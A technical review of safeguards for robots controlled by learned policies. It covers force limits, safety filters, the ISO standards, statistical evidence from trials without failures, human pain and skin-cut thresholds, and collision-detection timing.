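# Safeguards for robots controlled by learned policies: the evidence for force limits, speed monitoring, safe stops and constrained policies

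## Learned robot policies, their safeguards and what counts as evidence

A learned policy is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers train one by having it copy human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network toward those that earn more reward. Learned policies now make humanoids and four-legged robots walk, and let robot arms handle objects that nobody described to them in advance. Most robots still don't use them. About 5 million industrial robots are at work, and most deployed robots do a single repetitive job, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The paper also reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and cites a projection of about 82,000 for 2026.

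Many robots are strong enough to bruise or crush a person, whether they follow a written program or a learned policy. But engineers don't write out the movements a learned policy produces, so they can't check them beforehand by reading the program. Manufacturers and researchers therefore add safeguards, which are mechanisms, in training or at run time, meant to keep the robot from causing harm. Some limit contact force, while others slow the robot near people, stop it after a fault, or restrict what the policy learns to do. The evidence for how well these safeguards work varies widely in quality, and judging it takes some knowledge of how a policy drives a motor.

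### From sensor reading to motor torque

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, describe a typical arrangement in full. Their robot is a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motor-driven joints. Forty times a second the policy receives an observation: the body's tilt and rotation rate from an inertial sensor, the angles and speeds of the leg joints, the policy's own previous output, a clock signal for the gait, and the walking velocity that the operator wants. The network returns one number for each leg joint. That number is an offset *a* from a fixed reference posture *q₀*, and the sum of the two is a target angle:

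q_target = q₀ + a

A target angle moves nothing by itself. A second program, the motor controller, runs ten times as often (400 times a second on the H1) and converts the gap between the target and the actual angle *q* into a torque τ:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

K_p is a stiffness, K_d a damping factor, and q̇ the speed of the joint. The joint behaves like a spring that pulls toward the target, with a damper to prevent overshoot, so a policy that outputs only positions still commands force. If K_p is 100 newton-metres per radian and the arm is 0.2 radians short of its target, the spring term is 20 newton-metres, which is a push of 40 newtons at a hand half a metre from the joint. If a person is standing in the way and the policy keeps moving the target forward, the gap and the push both grow.

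The other robot in that work, a Kinova Gen3 arm, has the same two layers. Its policy sends 100 commands a second and its controller sends 1,000. Training includes the controller, or a simulated copy of it, and Muraccioli and colleagues infer that engineers cannot treat the policy and the controller separately. If the stiffness changes, the same network output produces a different movement.

Other policies output commands in other forms. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to pick small objects out of a person's palm with a UR3e arm. The policy outputs a small displacement of the robot's hand in three directions, and a conventional program calculates the joint angles. Larger models often produce a batch of actions at once. π0, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, predicts 50 actions and executes 16 or 25 of them before it computes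 new ones, according to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). New camera images therefore do not change the plan for 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, depending on the robot's command rate. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a safeguard outside the policy has to protect them during that time.

### Four places for a safeguard

The earliest place to add a safeguard is the training objective. For example, the designer can subtract reward for hard contact or end the practice episode whenever a joint passes its limit, and the network gradually learns to favour behaviour that avoids both. A constrained policy, which is trained to earn reward while keeping stated costs under limits, is a safeguard of this kind. Such safeguards are entirely in the network's weights, so nothing extra runs on the robot after training.

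A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motor controller that checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with a nearby safe one. Muraccioli and colleagues built theirs from control barrier functions, which are functions of the robot's state that stay non-negative while the robot is safe. On the H1, the filter ran on an ordinary Intel laptop processor. It solved a small optimisation problem at every controller step, and the whole computation took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available. The H1 accepts only position targets, so the program has to convert the filter's torque into a target that makes the built-in controller produce that torque. The filter also needs a model of the robot's masses and joints.

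The motor controller can enforce its own limits, such as a cap on torque or joint speed, or a lower spring constant. These limits can't adjust to the robot's surroundings, because the controller receives only joint angles and motor currents. But they act hundreds of times a second, whatever the policy outputs.

The independent safety-rated system is outside the chain and consists of a laser scanner, light curtain or stop button wired to a controller that can stop the robot. Safety-rated means that the maker has built and assessed the safeguard to a functional-safety standard, with a stated rate of dangerous failure. When somebody steps into the scanner's field, the system triggers a protective stop, after which work can resume. Pressing the button triggers an emergency stop, which overrides everything else. Both kinds of stop come in categories that differ in when the motors lose power. Neither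 depends on the policy. The scanner takes no input from the network, so the network cannot disable it by misreading a scene.

Gao and colleagues sketch similar computing hardware, in which a graphics processor runs the policy, a small real-time microcontroller checks the robot's state and commands, and the motor drives control the current. They caution that running layers at different speeds does not protect people by itself, and that some component still has to reject stale or inadmissible commands.

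### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Training can greatly reduce how often a policy applies high force. When Mulkana and colleagues rewarded their policy only for reaching the hand, it pressed on the simulated palm with more than 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. When they added reward terms for low force, smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand, the figure fell to 0.2%. Without such training, later safeguards would have to handle many more high-force contacts.

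But reward and cost terms shape a policy's average behavior over the situations visited in training, whereas a limit has to hold at every instant on the actual machine. A policy can break a limit when it starts from an unfamiliar state. Muraccioli and colleagues took a publicly available reaching policy for the Kinova arm and started it from the manufacturer's default posture instead of the one used in training. The arm ran past a joint limit, and the hardware's own safety shutdown stopped it. That policy was trained without constraints, so the episode doesn't show how well constrained training works, but it does show that a different starting posture can be enough to take a network outside the conditions it was trained on.

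The H1 gives a more direct test, because its walking policy was trained under constraints on joint position, torque and ankle collision. In runs of about a minute on the real robot, the policy alone produced 10.04 violations a second. A violation is an instant or episode in which the robot exceeds a stated limit, whether or not anyone is harmed. Torque accounted for 8.97 of these and joint speed for 1.05, but training had not constrained joint speed, so those violations should not count against the policy. In simulation, the same policy exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times a second, so the constraint had not fully held even there, and the rate nearly tripled on hardware. With the filter switched on, the total on the real robot fell to 0.80 a second, all of it joint speed.

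Part of the reason is that simulated robots differ slightly from the real ones. The mass in the H1's official model file was off by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the real robot's mass, and Muraccioli and colleagues corrected it by hand to a closer but still inexact value. On the UR3e, Mulkana and colleagues found that only half of 30 real reaching movements ended within a centimetre of the goal, with an average vertical error of 4.2 centimetres. They blame joint friction, motor delay and contact modelling, and partly their own filter, which suppresses small corrections near the target.

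Developers often respond by randomly varying friction, mass and delay in simulation, so that the policy is trained on many versions of the robot. According to Gao and colleagues, too narrow a range misses the conditions of real use, too broad a range wastes the network's capacity, and no range covers contact effects that the simulator leaves out.

### The main standards

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the robot installed with its tool and surroundings. The third edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. It details the safety functions: emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and the two functions that matter most where people share the robot's space. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it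 is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force, pressure or energy of that contact under a limit.

Rules for shared workspaces used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016, which also set limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. ISO has now moved most of that document into Part 2. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified as collaborative. For example, a gentle arm can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

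Companies that install robots assess the risks under a more general standard, ISO 12100, before choosing safeguards. Novak, Weistroffer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reinforcement Learning for Selection and Parameterization of Appropriate Prevention Measures*, describe current practice as largely manual. Experts rate each hazard for severity, exposure, avoidability and probability of occurrence, then use a matrix to convert the ratings into a risk level. The matrices are not standardised, so two organisations can grade the same hazard differently.

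ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that exclude the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. Its scope statement leaves out medical and healthcare robots, service robots that the public can approach, and consumer products (ISO, 2025). A humanoid robot in a home kitchen therefore falls outside the standard, even if the same machine would do well in a factory. Industrial mobile robots have their own American series of standards, R15.08. Its third and last part, on the duties of the companies that use these robots, appeared in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

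Research has not followed these documents closely. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies and found that most concern physical safety, while standardisation gets much less attention and the adoption of key safety standards lags behind the technology. A laboratory result quoted in newtons may not have been measured by the procedure a factory would have to use.

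### Kinds of evidence

A proof under assumptions shows mathematically that a limit holds if the model is right. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that their filter keeps joint speeds within the limit if the robot tracks the commanded accelerations perfectly. They also prove that if tracking errors stay below some bound, the speed may exceed the limit only by an amount proportional to that bound. Neither result applies if the optimisation problem has no solution at some instant. The measurements fit these assumptions, with no violations in simulation, where the model was almost exact, and 0.80 per second on the real H1, where it was less accurate.

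It also matters which quantity a proof bounds. Mulkana and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the kinetic energy of the robot's hand below 0.30 joules, or about 0.8 metres a second for the 0.93-kilogram mass they assume. They argue that this also bounds contact force, but force depends on how abruptly the person's hand stops the robot's, which an energy limit alone does not determine.

Simulation is cheap, and a robot can fail in it without damaging anything or hurting anyone, so the most demanding comparisons tend to be simulated. Muraccioli and colleagues ran 200 matched trials per controller in simulation, with aggressive walking commands and on rough ground, and cite hardware risk as one reason for doing so. Tests on hardware without people present include real friction, delay and weight, but they usually last minutes and use one robot.

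Tests with instrumented dummies and force gauges also include physical contact. Experimenters can use much harder impacts than an ethics committee would allow with a volunteer, so these tests are well suited to studying a robot's worst-case behavior. However, a dummy does not reproduce human reactions such as flinching or leaning on the robot's arm.

Trials with people test a robot with real hands and real behaviour, but only within a range that the organisers already think harmless. Participants' behaviour can also make the robot look better than it is. In handover trials that Mulkana and colleagues ran, participants were told to act cautiously, and some shifted their hands slightly to help the gripper. The researchers say this did not affect the force readings, but the readings come only from trials with careful, cooperative adults.

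Field use gives the most direct evidence of safety, but only if someone also recorded the exposure, meaning how many robots ran, for how many hours and near how many people. A high success rate can still mean many failures when robots are used heavily. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which means 100 mistakes a day.

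Within any of these kinds, a study is stronger evidence if it includes runs without the safeguard, uses a learned policy, and measures harm or something close to it. The handover trials used a learned policy and measured forces with real people, but they included no hardware runs without the filter. We therefore can't tell how much of the gentleness came from the filter and how much from the policy, the robot arm's own controller or the volunteers. The H1 test did include runs without the filter, and it reported that the filter cut violations of the robot's joint torque and speed limits by 92%. That is good for the gearboxes, but the test did not measure contact with a person, and nobody has measured how the reduction affects the risk of injury.

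### What a run without failures can show

Safety studies often report that nothing went wrong. How much comfort that offers depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

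p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Sixty trials without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying reinforcement-learning policies, uses the same formula at a lower confidence level, 90%, so it needs only about 45 episodes without a failure for the same 5% limit. If some trials fail, the tester needs more of them, and many more when the observed failure rate is close to the rate the tester hopes to rule out.

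The handover study reports that every force in its 360 trials was below 10 newtons. It uses 50 newtons as its safety limit. By the formula, the chance of exceeding that limit is at most 0.83% per trial. One trial over the limit would have raised this upper bound to about 1.3%.

The 360 trials may not be independent, because they came from twelve people who each did 30 (five objects, two hand positions, three repetitions). Mulkana and colleagues report marked differences between participants, some of whom consistently let the robot press harder. If failures cluster completely, so that the robot is either safe with a given person or not, the study has only twelve independent observations. Zero failures in 12 gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of people with whom the robot is unsafe. However, the degrees of freedom in the paper's analysis of variance correspond to eight participants rather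 than twelve. With eight, the bound would be 31%.

Complete clustering is the most pessimistic assumption. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same person. With ρ at 0.1, the 360 trials count as about 92 independent trials, and the bound on failures per trial is roughly 3%. With ρ at 0.5, they count as 23, and the bound is about 12%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a study without failures, so the bound should be given as a range. The measured forces provide some further evidence. Ninety-five percent of the peaks were under 7 newtons, far below 50, which makes a failure under the same conditions less likely than the failure count alone implies. How much less likely depends on assumptions about rare high forces, which cannot be checked with a few hundred gentle handovers.

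Trials can depend on each other even when they don't involve the same person. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory tasks, each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so the benchmark counts whole runs. For claims about objects that a robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects rather than attempts. By that rule, the handover study is weak evidence about any new object, because zero failures across its five objects only puts an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

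Running too few trials also makes comparisons unreliable. If an unfiltered policy breaks a limit in 1% of trials, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will show no violations, and the filter will then seem to make no difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* repeats a warning from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they have too few trials.

### Failure rates per hour

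Makers of safety-rated equipment use a different scale, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves a safety function unable to act when needed. ISO 13849-1 uses this probability to grade safety functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061, which adapts it for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose. The table gives the performance-level bands as Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* reproduces them from the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1, alongside the matching SIL for functions in continuous or frequent use. The last column applies the rule of three to hours instead of trials.

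| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failure-free hours needed to show a rate below the band's upper edge (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | none | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 30 million |

Performance Level d and SIL 2 are common ratings for robot safeguards. IDEC, a Japanese maker of safety components, lists a laser scanner with both. Showing by testing alone that such a safeguard fails dangerously less than once in a million hours would require three million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to running a hundred units day and night for nearly three and a half years.

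Manufacturers instead calculate the rate. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists four inputs: the circuit's architecture (for example, whether a second channel takes over when the first fails), the average time to dangerous failure of its components, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and a score for measures against a single event disabling several parts at once. For more complicated designs, the technical report ISO/TR 13849-3 (ISO, 2026) covers computing the rate with Markov models, which track how a system moves between working, faulty and failed states. The result covers the whole chain from sensor to motor cut-off, so a poor relay leads to a poor rating even if the scanner is good.

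None of this carries over easily to a neural network. The calculation needs parts that wear out or break at known rates, but a network can output a bad command in an unfamiliar state while working exactly as trained. The policy itself must therefore be tested, and testing provides much weaker evidence. Even at a generous minute each, 360 handovers take six hours. Six hours without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below one every two hours, a bound about half a million times the upper limit for level d. This is the practical argument for making the final safeguard a simple device whose failure rate an engineer can compute.

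However, the rating covers only the chance that the function fails to act, not whether acting will be enough. The rating stays the same even if a level d scanner is aimed at the wrong patch of floor or a force limiter is set too high for the part of the body that the arm hits.

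## How much contact a human body can take

A force limiter protects people only if its setting is low enough for the body part the robot hits. Researchers have looked for safe settings by pressing and striking volunteers until it began to hurt, and by hitting pigs' feet with sharp metal until the skin broke. The results vary a great deal, and the limits in the robot standards are at least as uncertain as the studies they are based on.

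### Force, pressure and energy

Force, in newtons, is the total push on the body. Pressure is that force divided by the contact area, so 100 newtons applied to a thigh through a flat pad is harmless, but the same force can drive a screwdriver into it. The moving robot's energy, in joules, is half its mass times the square of its speed. A controller can calculate this energy before contact, whereas force and pressure exist only once contact has begun.

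*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) follows the ISO standard in distinguishing the transient force, the peak in roughly the first half second of contact, from the quasi-static force, the sustained pressing afterwards. A robot that stops when it senses a collision can shorten the pressing, but it usually reacts too late to lower the peak.

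Sustained pressing matters mostly in clamping contact, where the robot traps a body part against something else. In free contact the body part recoils, which also softens the initial blow. If a robot of mass m_r hits a body part of mass m_h at speed *v*, the energy available to deform the tissue is

T = ½ μ v², where μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part it hits. A 4-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second has 2 joules of kinetic energy. If it hits a free hand and forearm, which the standard counts as 2.6 kilograms, μ is about 1.6 kilograms and the tissue absorbs at most 0.8 joules. If the hand is lying on a table, m_h is effectively infinite and the tissue can absorb all 2 joules.

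### Where pain begins

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 document on workspaces shared by people and robots, set its contact limits at the onset of pain. According to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), there were no accurate data on mild injuries, and pain starts at lower loads than injury. The pressure limits came from a University of Mainz study that clamped 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body. The limits for blunt contact had weaker support. The drafters estimated them from the literature and regarded them as preliminary.

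Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, set out to replace those estimates. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the body at 1 millimetre a second until the volunteer pressed a switch. To imitate impact, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". The rod and pendulum carried either an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges or a 30-millimetre foam disc. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

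With the foam disc, pain began at these average forces:

| Body part | Slow pressing (N) | Impact (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 32 ± 24 | 56 ± 28 |
| Forehead | 77 ± 58 | 117 ± 98 |
| Back of the hand | 114 ± 50 | 209 ± 96 |
| Palm | 118 ± 77 | 283 ± 143 |

The standard deviations, shown after the ± signs, are large. Across the body, the impact limits that Behrens and colleagues derived for blunt surfaces averaged 1.8 times the pressing limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial of impacts at two places on the body, also gives a typical ratio of about two.

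Behrens and colleagues set their pain limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, to match the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066. At that limit, three people in four already feel some pain. For a blunt blow to the back of the hand, the limit is 252 newtons. On the same fitted curve, the median threshold is about 190 newtons, and one person in twenty feels pain by about 89 newtons.

The handover trials described earlier set a safety limit of 50 newtons. According to the curves, a blunt surface pressed steadily on the palm with that force would cause pain in about a quarter of women and 7% of men, though the estimate for women comes from only 13 volunteers. The robot in those trials pressed with far less force than the limit allowed.

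A pain limit leaves some margin before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts, and their own tests injured no one. They ask whether pain limits are too strict, since they force robots to move slowly.

### Disagreements and missing people

Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz experiment on a control group of 11 people, using the same kind of apparatus and the same block. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as the control group's. For the abdomen, the Mainz pressure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and the control group's was 49. The Mainz figure is hard to believe, because soft tissue spreads the load and such a pressure would need a force of roughly 335 newtons, while the Mainz team reported a force threshold of 36. But eleven people are too few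 to estimate a 90th percentile reliably, so the control group's results cast doubt on the Mainz figures but can't replace them.

Park and colleagues pressed a block of the same size against 90 Korean men at 15 places. Average pain thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. These results were closer to the control group's, at about 20% higher on average. Part of the remaining difference may come from how the studies defined pain. Behrens and colleagues asked for the first slightly painful feeling, while Park and colleagues asked for 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. In many cases, the pressing left dents and redness that faded within hours.

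The volunteers do not represent everyone a robot might hit. Park and colleagues tested only men aged 20 to 50, and those under 30 had lower thresholds than the older men at every site. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men. Behrens and colleagues included women and found that men's thresholds at the breastbone were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high as women's. But they calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male, so the limits are too high for women at sites where men's thresholds are much higher.

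Their volunteers were aged 16 to 67, and doctors screened out anyone whose health could cause complications. They also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could damage vital nerves. The proposed neck limit is instead 1.2 times the temple limit. None of these studies covers young children, frail older people or hospital patients, so their limits can't simply be applied to a robot in a home or a ward.

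### When the skin breaks

The pain studies used rounded or padded surfaces, but robots also hold screwdrivers, circuit boards and sheet metal. To study cuts, a group at the Technical University of Munich used pigs' feet. A pig's dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, have skin, tendon and bone arranged somewhat like a human finger.

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied clamping by dropping weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto dew claws 351 times, at 0.2 to 2 metres a second. Each weight ended in one of three aluminium shapes: a right-angled wedge, a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick, or the pointed corner of a tetrahedron, which the researchers call an edge. After each drop, they examined the skin, then opened the claw to look for damage to muscle and bone.

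The edge left only imprints at an average of 197 newtons, cut the pig skin at 496 and injured bone at 796. The forces varied widely, with a standard deviation of 391 newtons for cuts, and the team repeated each combination of weight and speed only three times. In 117 further drops on chicken drumsticks, the edge cut the skin at an average of 78 newtons, less than a sixth of the force for pig skin. Chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand, while pig skin can be thicker and is toughened by heating at the slaughterhouse. Pig bone seems a better match, since it broke at forces similar to those that break the fingers of human cadavers.

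The team then used the data to choose speeds for a real robot arm. Neither a screwdriver moving at 0.1 metres a second nor a circuit board moving at 0.2 metres a second cut the skin when it hit the bone of a dew claw, in 16 and 13 hits respectively. By the formula for runs without failures, the true cut rate for the screwdriver could still be as high as 17%.

To test free contact, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, hung the pig's foot on one pendulum and the metal shape on another. The foot's pendulum had the mass of a human forearm or whole arm, and the shape's had the mass of a lightweight robot, about 3 to 9 kilograms. Speed made a large difference across the 720 impacts. With the heavier arm, the edge cut the skin in 63% of all impacts at up to 2 metres a second, 32% of those at up to 1 metre a second, and 17% of those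 at up to half a metre a second. The wedge and the sheet made no cuts at speeds up to half a metre a second.

Those blows landed at right angles, while many real ones glance off. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 free impacts at 45 and 70 degrees. The skin withstood more than twice as much energy in these glancing impacts as in head-on ones. The lowest energies that broke it were about 0.8 joules for the edge, 1.1 for the sheet and 2.7 for the wedge. But the gentlest blow with the edge carried about 0.7 joules, so the true threshold for that shape may be lower, and the researchers call for tests at lower energies. They also found no usable pattern in the measured forces, which is one more reason to state limits for sharp objects in joules.

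### Energy limits by body part

Thumm and colleagues combined the two 2024 pig studies with the blunt limits in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installed robots. They needed the numbers for the SARA shield, a safeguard that slows a robot arm before a possible collision. Their limits, in joules, are:

| Contact | Hand | Lower arm | Upper arm | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
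| Blunt, clamping or free | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| Wedge, clamping | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Edge, clamping | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sheet, clamping | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Wedge, free | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Edge, free | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Sheet, free | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

A robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 0.49 joules at about 0.5 metres a second, 0.11 joules at 0.23, and 0.02 joules at 0.1. The draft standard also has a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres a second as safe. At that speed the same robot carries 0.125 joules, slightly more than the limit for the face (0.11) and six times the limit for clamping by an edge (0.02). Thumm and colleagues similarly object that the mode fails for heavy robots and accounts only for blunt shapes.

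Some of the table's values are rough. The sharp clamping limits are the same for every body part because they all come from dew claws, on the assumption that human skin is similar everywhere. The limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the blunt limits are meant to prevent pain and the sharp ones to prevent cuts. Since a wedge is no safer than a blunt surface, a cautious designer would apply whichever limit is lower.

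Thumm and colleagues say that critical skin injuries in free contact occur at 5 to 20 times the impact speed of clamping contact. In the underlying studies, Kirschner and colleagues say only that the robot masses and speeds that cause injury in free contact are more than double those in clamping. At equal mass, speed rises with the square root of energy, so the hand limits in the table imply a speed ratio of 2.9 for the sheet, 4.3 for the edge and 6.3 for the wedge. Recoil explains only part of this difference, since it would raise the tolerable speed by a factor of about 1.6 for a 4-kilogram robot and a 2.6-kilogram forearm. The rest may come from differences between the two test rigs and from the large steps in mass and speed. Free contact is clearly less dangerous than clamping, but a factor of 20 is too optimistic for design.

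### From energy to force

Test equipment measures force, so engineers need to convert an energy limit into a force limit. The standard does this by treating the body part as a spring of stiffness *K*. A spring compressed by a distance *x* pushes back with a force F = Kx and stores an energy T = ½Kx². At the deepest point of the impact the spring has absorbed all the energy *T*, so x = √(2T/K), and substituting this into F = Kx gives the peak force:

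F = √(2KT)

The usual stiffness for the hand is 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. At the energy limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact, the peak force is √(2 × 75,000 × 0.49), about 271 newtons. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre in ISO/TS 15066, and its limit of 1.6 joules gives about 283 newtons. The chest can take about three times the energy at nearly the same force because it compresses further.

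Unlike an ideal spring, real tissue stiffens as it compresses and damps the blow. Behrens and colleagues call the spring model a considerable simplification, although they note that other researchers found its force estimates good. Errors in the assumed stiffness have a moderate effect on the estimated force. A hand twice as stiff as assumed would experience 41% more force than predicted.

Thumm and colleagues also claim that the clamping tests show the ISO limits to be too high to prevent skin damage from sharp shapes. The conversion helps in judging this claim. The gap is wide in energy, where the blunt limit for the hand is about 25 times the clamping limit for an edge, but it is less clear in force. The edge cut pig skin at 496 newtons on average, well above 271, but the spread was so wide that many cuts must have happened below 271. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the ISO thresholds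 come from blunt impacts, and the standards advise designers to keep edges and corners out of contact altogether, so the blunt limit does not cover cases such as a robot holding a screwdriver.

### The mass behind a blow

To get from an energy limit to a speed limit, an engineer needs the robot's mass, and the weight on the data sheet is the wrong figure. A door feels heavier if you push it near the hinge than at the handle. In the same way, a robot arm presents a different mass depending on its posture, the point of contact and the direction of movement. This is its reflected mass. For a contact in direction *u* it is

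m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here the matrix *B* describes how the arm's mass resists movement of its joints, and the matrix *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm moves.

The standard offers a shortcut, which counts half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus whatever it carries. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, worked through it for a KUKA LBR iiwa, an arm of 23.9 kilograms. Half of that is about 12 kilograms. Combined with 40 kilograms for a person's chest, it gives a reduced mass of 9.2 kilograms. Rearranging the spring model gives the highest permissible speed:

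v = F / √(μK)

With a permitted force of 240 newtons and the chest's stiffness, the calculated speed limit is 0.50 metres a second. Svarny and colleagues ran the robot at 0.42 to be safe, and stopped it completely whenever someone's head came close, because they read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot to touch the head.

According to Thumm and colleagues, Kirschner and co-workers showed in 2021 that the half-mass rule is incorrect, and engineers should use reflected mass instead. The two methods can give very different masses. Kirschner and colleagues say 3 to 6 kilograms is typical for a Franka Emika arm, and for the screwdriver test the team found a posture that lowered the reflected mass to 1.5 kilograms. If the KUKA arm's effective mass were 4 kilograms instead of 12, the same calculation would allow a speed of 0.80 metres a second.

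In that case the shortcut only makes the robot slower than necessary, but in others it can allow dangerous speeds. When an arm is almost straight and moves along its own length, its joints can hardly give way, and the reflected mass can rise far above half the robot's weight. An engineer can check a written program's postures in advance because they repeat, but a learned policy may reach the same point in a different posture each time. Its speed limit therefore has to be set for the worst posture or adjusted continuously as the reflected mass changes.

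## Keeping a learned robot's contact forces within a limit

A designer can build a contact force limit into a robot in four ways. Training can subtract reward for hard contact until the policy learns to make contact gently. The motor controller can act like a soft spring, so that the arm gives way when something blocks it. A filter can cap the arm's speed, and therefore its kinetic energy, before the arm touches anyone. A collision detector can stop the arm after it has touched someone.

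These safeguards differ in what they protect against. A soft spring limits how hard the arm keeps pressing, but an energy cap does more to soften the initial impact, which comes mostly from the arm's momentum. A detector shortens the contact. Training can reduce both the impact and the pressing, but only as far as the policy has learned to.

### Why stopping on contact comes too late for the peak

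The spring model of the body also gives the timing of a collision. A mass μ that runs into a spring of stiffness *K* reaches the deepest point after a quarter of an oscillation:

t_peak = (π/2) √(μ/K)

In the earlier example of a 4-kilogram robot hitting a free hand and forearm, the reduced mass μ is 1.6 kilograms and the force peaks after about 7 milliseconds. If the hand is lying on a table, μ is 4 kilograms and the force peaks after 11 milliseconds. In a blow to the chest, which is softer, the force peaks after about 19 milliseconds. Speed does not appear in the formula, so slowing the robot lowers the peak force without delaying it.

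Detectors usually need longer than that. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) divides a collision into three phases. In the impact phase, the robot and whatever it hits reach the same speed, while the robot's controller has no information about the contact yet and continues the movement. In the sensing phase, the force rises until it crosses a detection threshold. The robot accelerates away only in the reaction phase.

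The threshold can't be very low, because errors in the robot's model look like outside forces. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) set it at 12 newtons for this reason. The robot in that study has several legs that move one platform, and its detector estimates outside forces without a sensor at the point of contact. When the robot hit or trapped a soft traffic cone, detection took 9 to 58 milliseconds. A hand is stiffer than a cone, so the force would rise faster and might trigger the detector sooner. But even the shortest delay is longer than the 7 milliseconds to the peak, and the robot still has to brake after detection.

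Heavier robots can take longer to detect a collision. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a wheeled robot ran into a 13.6-kilogram sliding dummy at 0.22 metres a second. The estimated force crossed the detection threshold after 105 milliseconds. A robot moving at that speed travels 2.3 centimetres in that time.

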